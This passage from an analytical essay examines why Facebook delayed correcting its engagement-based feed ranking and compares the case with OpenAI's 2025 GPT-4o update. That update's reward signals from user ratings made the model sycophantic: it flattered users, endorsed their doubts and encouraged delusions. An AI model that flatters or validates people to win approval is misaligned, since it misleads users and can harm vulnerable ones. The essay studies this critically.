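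Project Daisy, the trial of hidden like counts, fits the first of those predictions, because revenue was among the commercial targets the company considered when it decided not to hide the counts by default. Other decisions fit less well. Facebook kept ranking its feed after a test in which revenue rose when ranking was removed. And although staff had concluded by early 2019 that raising MSI no longer brought more visits, Zuckerberg was still protecting MSI in April 2020. He may have feared that a fall in MSI would reduce visits even though a rise no longer increased them. But his decision looks more like loyalty to an established metric than a calculation about money.

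Zuckerberg rejected Haugen's account entirely. "The moral, business and product incentives all point in the opposite direction," he wrote in a post that Fortune (2021) quoted. This is a fair point about harm that advertisers or users notice, but a success metric can protect the ranking from correction when they don't notice the harm or can't trace it to the ranking. The company also objected that Haugen had never attended a "decision-point meeting" with top executives, according to Good Morning America. That weakens her testimony about the executives' motives, but not the evidence in the memos she copied.

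Doubt about the evidence, which was often weak, may explain some of Facebook's decisions, but it fits others poorly. Managers acting on such doubt would have adopted fixes once the evidence was strong, asked for more research where it was not, and been equally sceptical of good news. The quick response in India fits, because a fall in daily users is easy to measure and the company already knew that video would help. So does Stone's account of the work on manufactured virality, in which the first results showed no significant impact. But Facebook accepted the favourable half of its Instagram survey while rejecting the unfavourable half, and it ended Project Mercury when it could have run a better version. In its summary of the "bad for the world" demotion, the team gave the fall in sessions as the reason for trying something else and mentioned no doubt about the benefit.

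A third explanation is that Zuckerberg was in charge. He controls more than half of the voting shares, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. If this explanation is right, policy should follow his views, even when they conflict with the metrics, and change when he changes his mind. The 2018 overhaul fits because he expected it to reduce time spent. His approval of the emergency measures after the 2020 election also fits. But his control does not by itself predict which fixes will pass, and the metrics could still have shielded the system from correction. WRAL TechWire (2021) reports that Haugen said Zuckerberg had decided to let metrics drive decisions.

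The last alternative is that Facebook did correct its ranking, so little needs explaining. It cut the points for reactions, removed downstream MSI for two subjects, limited deep reshares in two countries and later gave comments less weight in ranking political content. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped its ranking would bring people closer, but the platform had become too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire. "There are no easy silver bullets," he said. On this view, two or three years is a normal time to repair such a large system.

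This is a good answer to the claim that the metrics prevented all correction, but it is less convincing about the form the corrections took. If complexity had been the only obstacle, the delays should have depended on how hard each fix was to understand and build. Facebook removed downstream MSI from civic posts first, although removing it from every post was technically simpler because that required no classifier. The simpler change would have put far more of the metric at risk. Either shielding or a deliberate preference for growth would explain that order. The two explanations differ over what managers believed about the harm, which the public documents rarely record.

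### A model withdrawn within days

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025 and reversed it much faster. The company trains the models behind ChatGPT partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the models to favour responses that score well. The weights of those signals shape a model's behaviour, much as the weights for likes and comments shape Facebook's feed. That month's update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

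OpenAI's launch decision closely fits the argument about Facebook. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that these users were more likely to come back daily, probably in part because the model flattered them. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the figures over their impressions and launched it.

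OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. On Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that usage had fallen, so the company may have acted while its main figures were still good.

Several things made this easier than correcting Facebook's feed. Users could see the fault for themselves. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", was told the idea had potential, and could post the answer publicly. Maya can't do the same with her Facebook feed, because she never sees how it would otherwise have been ranked. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so nobody had to argue about whether it was a fault. The company also had the previous version ready, and after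 three days few people had come to depend on the new one. By the time Facebook's staff had gathered their evidence, publishers and political parties had spent a year or more adapting to the 2018 score.

The fault's visibility was probably the most important of these, because a less visible version of it lasted much longer. The late-March model that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot that way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. In the meantime, some users had long conversations in which ChatGPT encouraged their delusions. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, though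 we can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot was the cause.

OpenAI admitted in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer post, it promised to block launches because of qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that policy, good metrics would no longer be enough for approval. The promise would be hardest to keep under commercial pressure, which soon came. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

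### The Facebook case in writing about AI

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, have cited Facebook's 2018 change for years, at first as a good example. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises an article on choosing the right metrics. According to the summary, Facebook studied well-being, consulted panels of users and went beyond counting likes, shares and comments. The leaked weights later showed that the score was largely a count of likes, shares and comments. The summary's recommendation to revise such metrics regularly in consultation with users was still sound, including for Facebook.

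*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), by Jonathan Stray and his co-authors, treats recommender systems as an alignment problem that already exists and describes how companies have changed real systems to promote well-being, diversity or accuracy. The common method, which they call "values engineering", is to have people label examples according to some value and then train a classifier on the labels. Facebook built its "bad for the world" model this way, but a better classifier would not by itself have made the fall in sessions acceptable to the company.

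*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) attributes social media's failure to its objective rather than to a lack of intelligence: "If outrage increases attention, the system learns outrage." It faults the usual objective for covering too short a period and too few of the people affected. Both criticisms apply to MSI, but the quoted sentence omits the role of Facebook's employees, who decided that a comment, which the models learned to predict, was worth 30 points.

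*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) draws a more useful distinction between a system that fails to do what its operator wants and one that does what its operator wants at society's expense. If Facebook wanted conversations that were good for people, the ranking failed in the first way. If it mainly wanted to stop the decline in comments, the ranking partly succeeded, but at society's expense. Facebook had both aims, so the case can illustrate either problem, but specifying goals better would have helped only with the first.

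The comparison is closest for AI systems trained on people's reactions, as the GPT-4o update shows. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) cites Stray's work on community well-being alongside research on sycophancy in chatbots. The comparison is much weaker for the fear that a capable AI system might resist correction. Facebook's ranking models could not resist a change to their weights, and engineers could have removed downstream MSI from the ranking of every post whenever Zuckerberg agreed.
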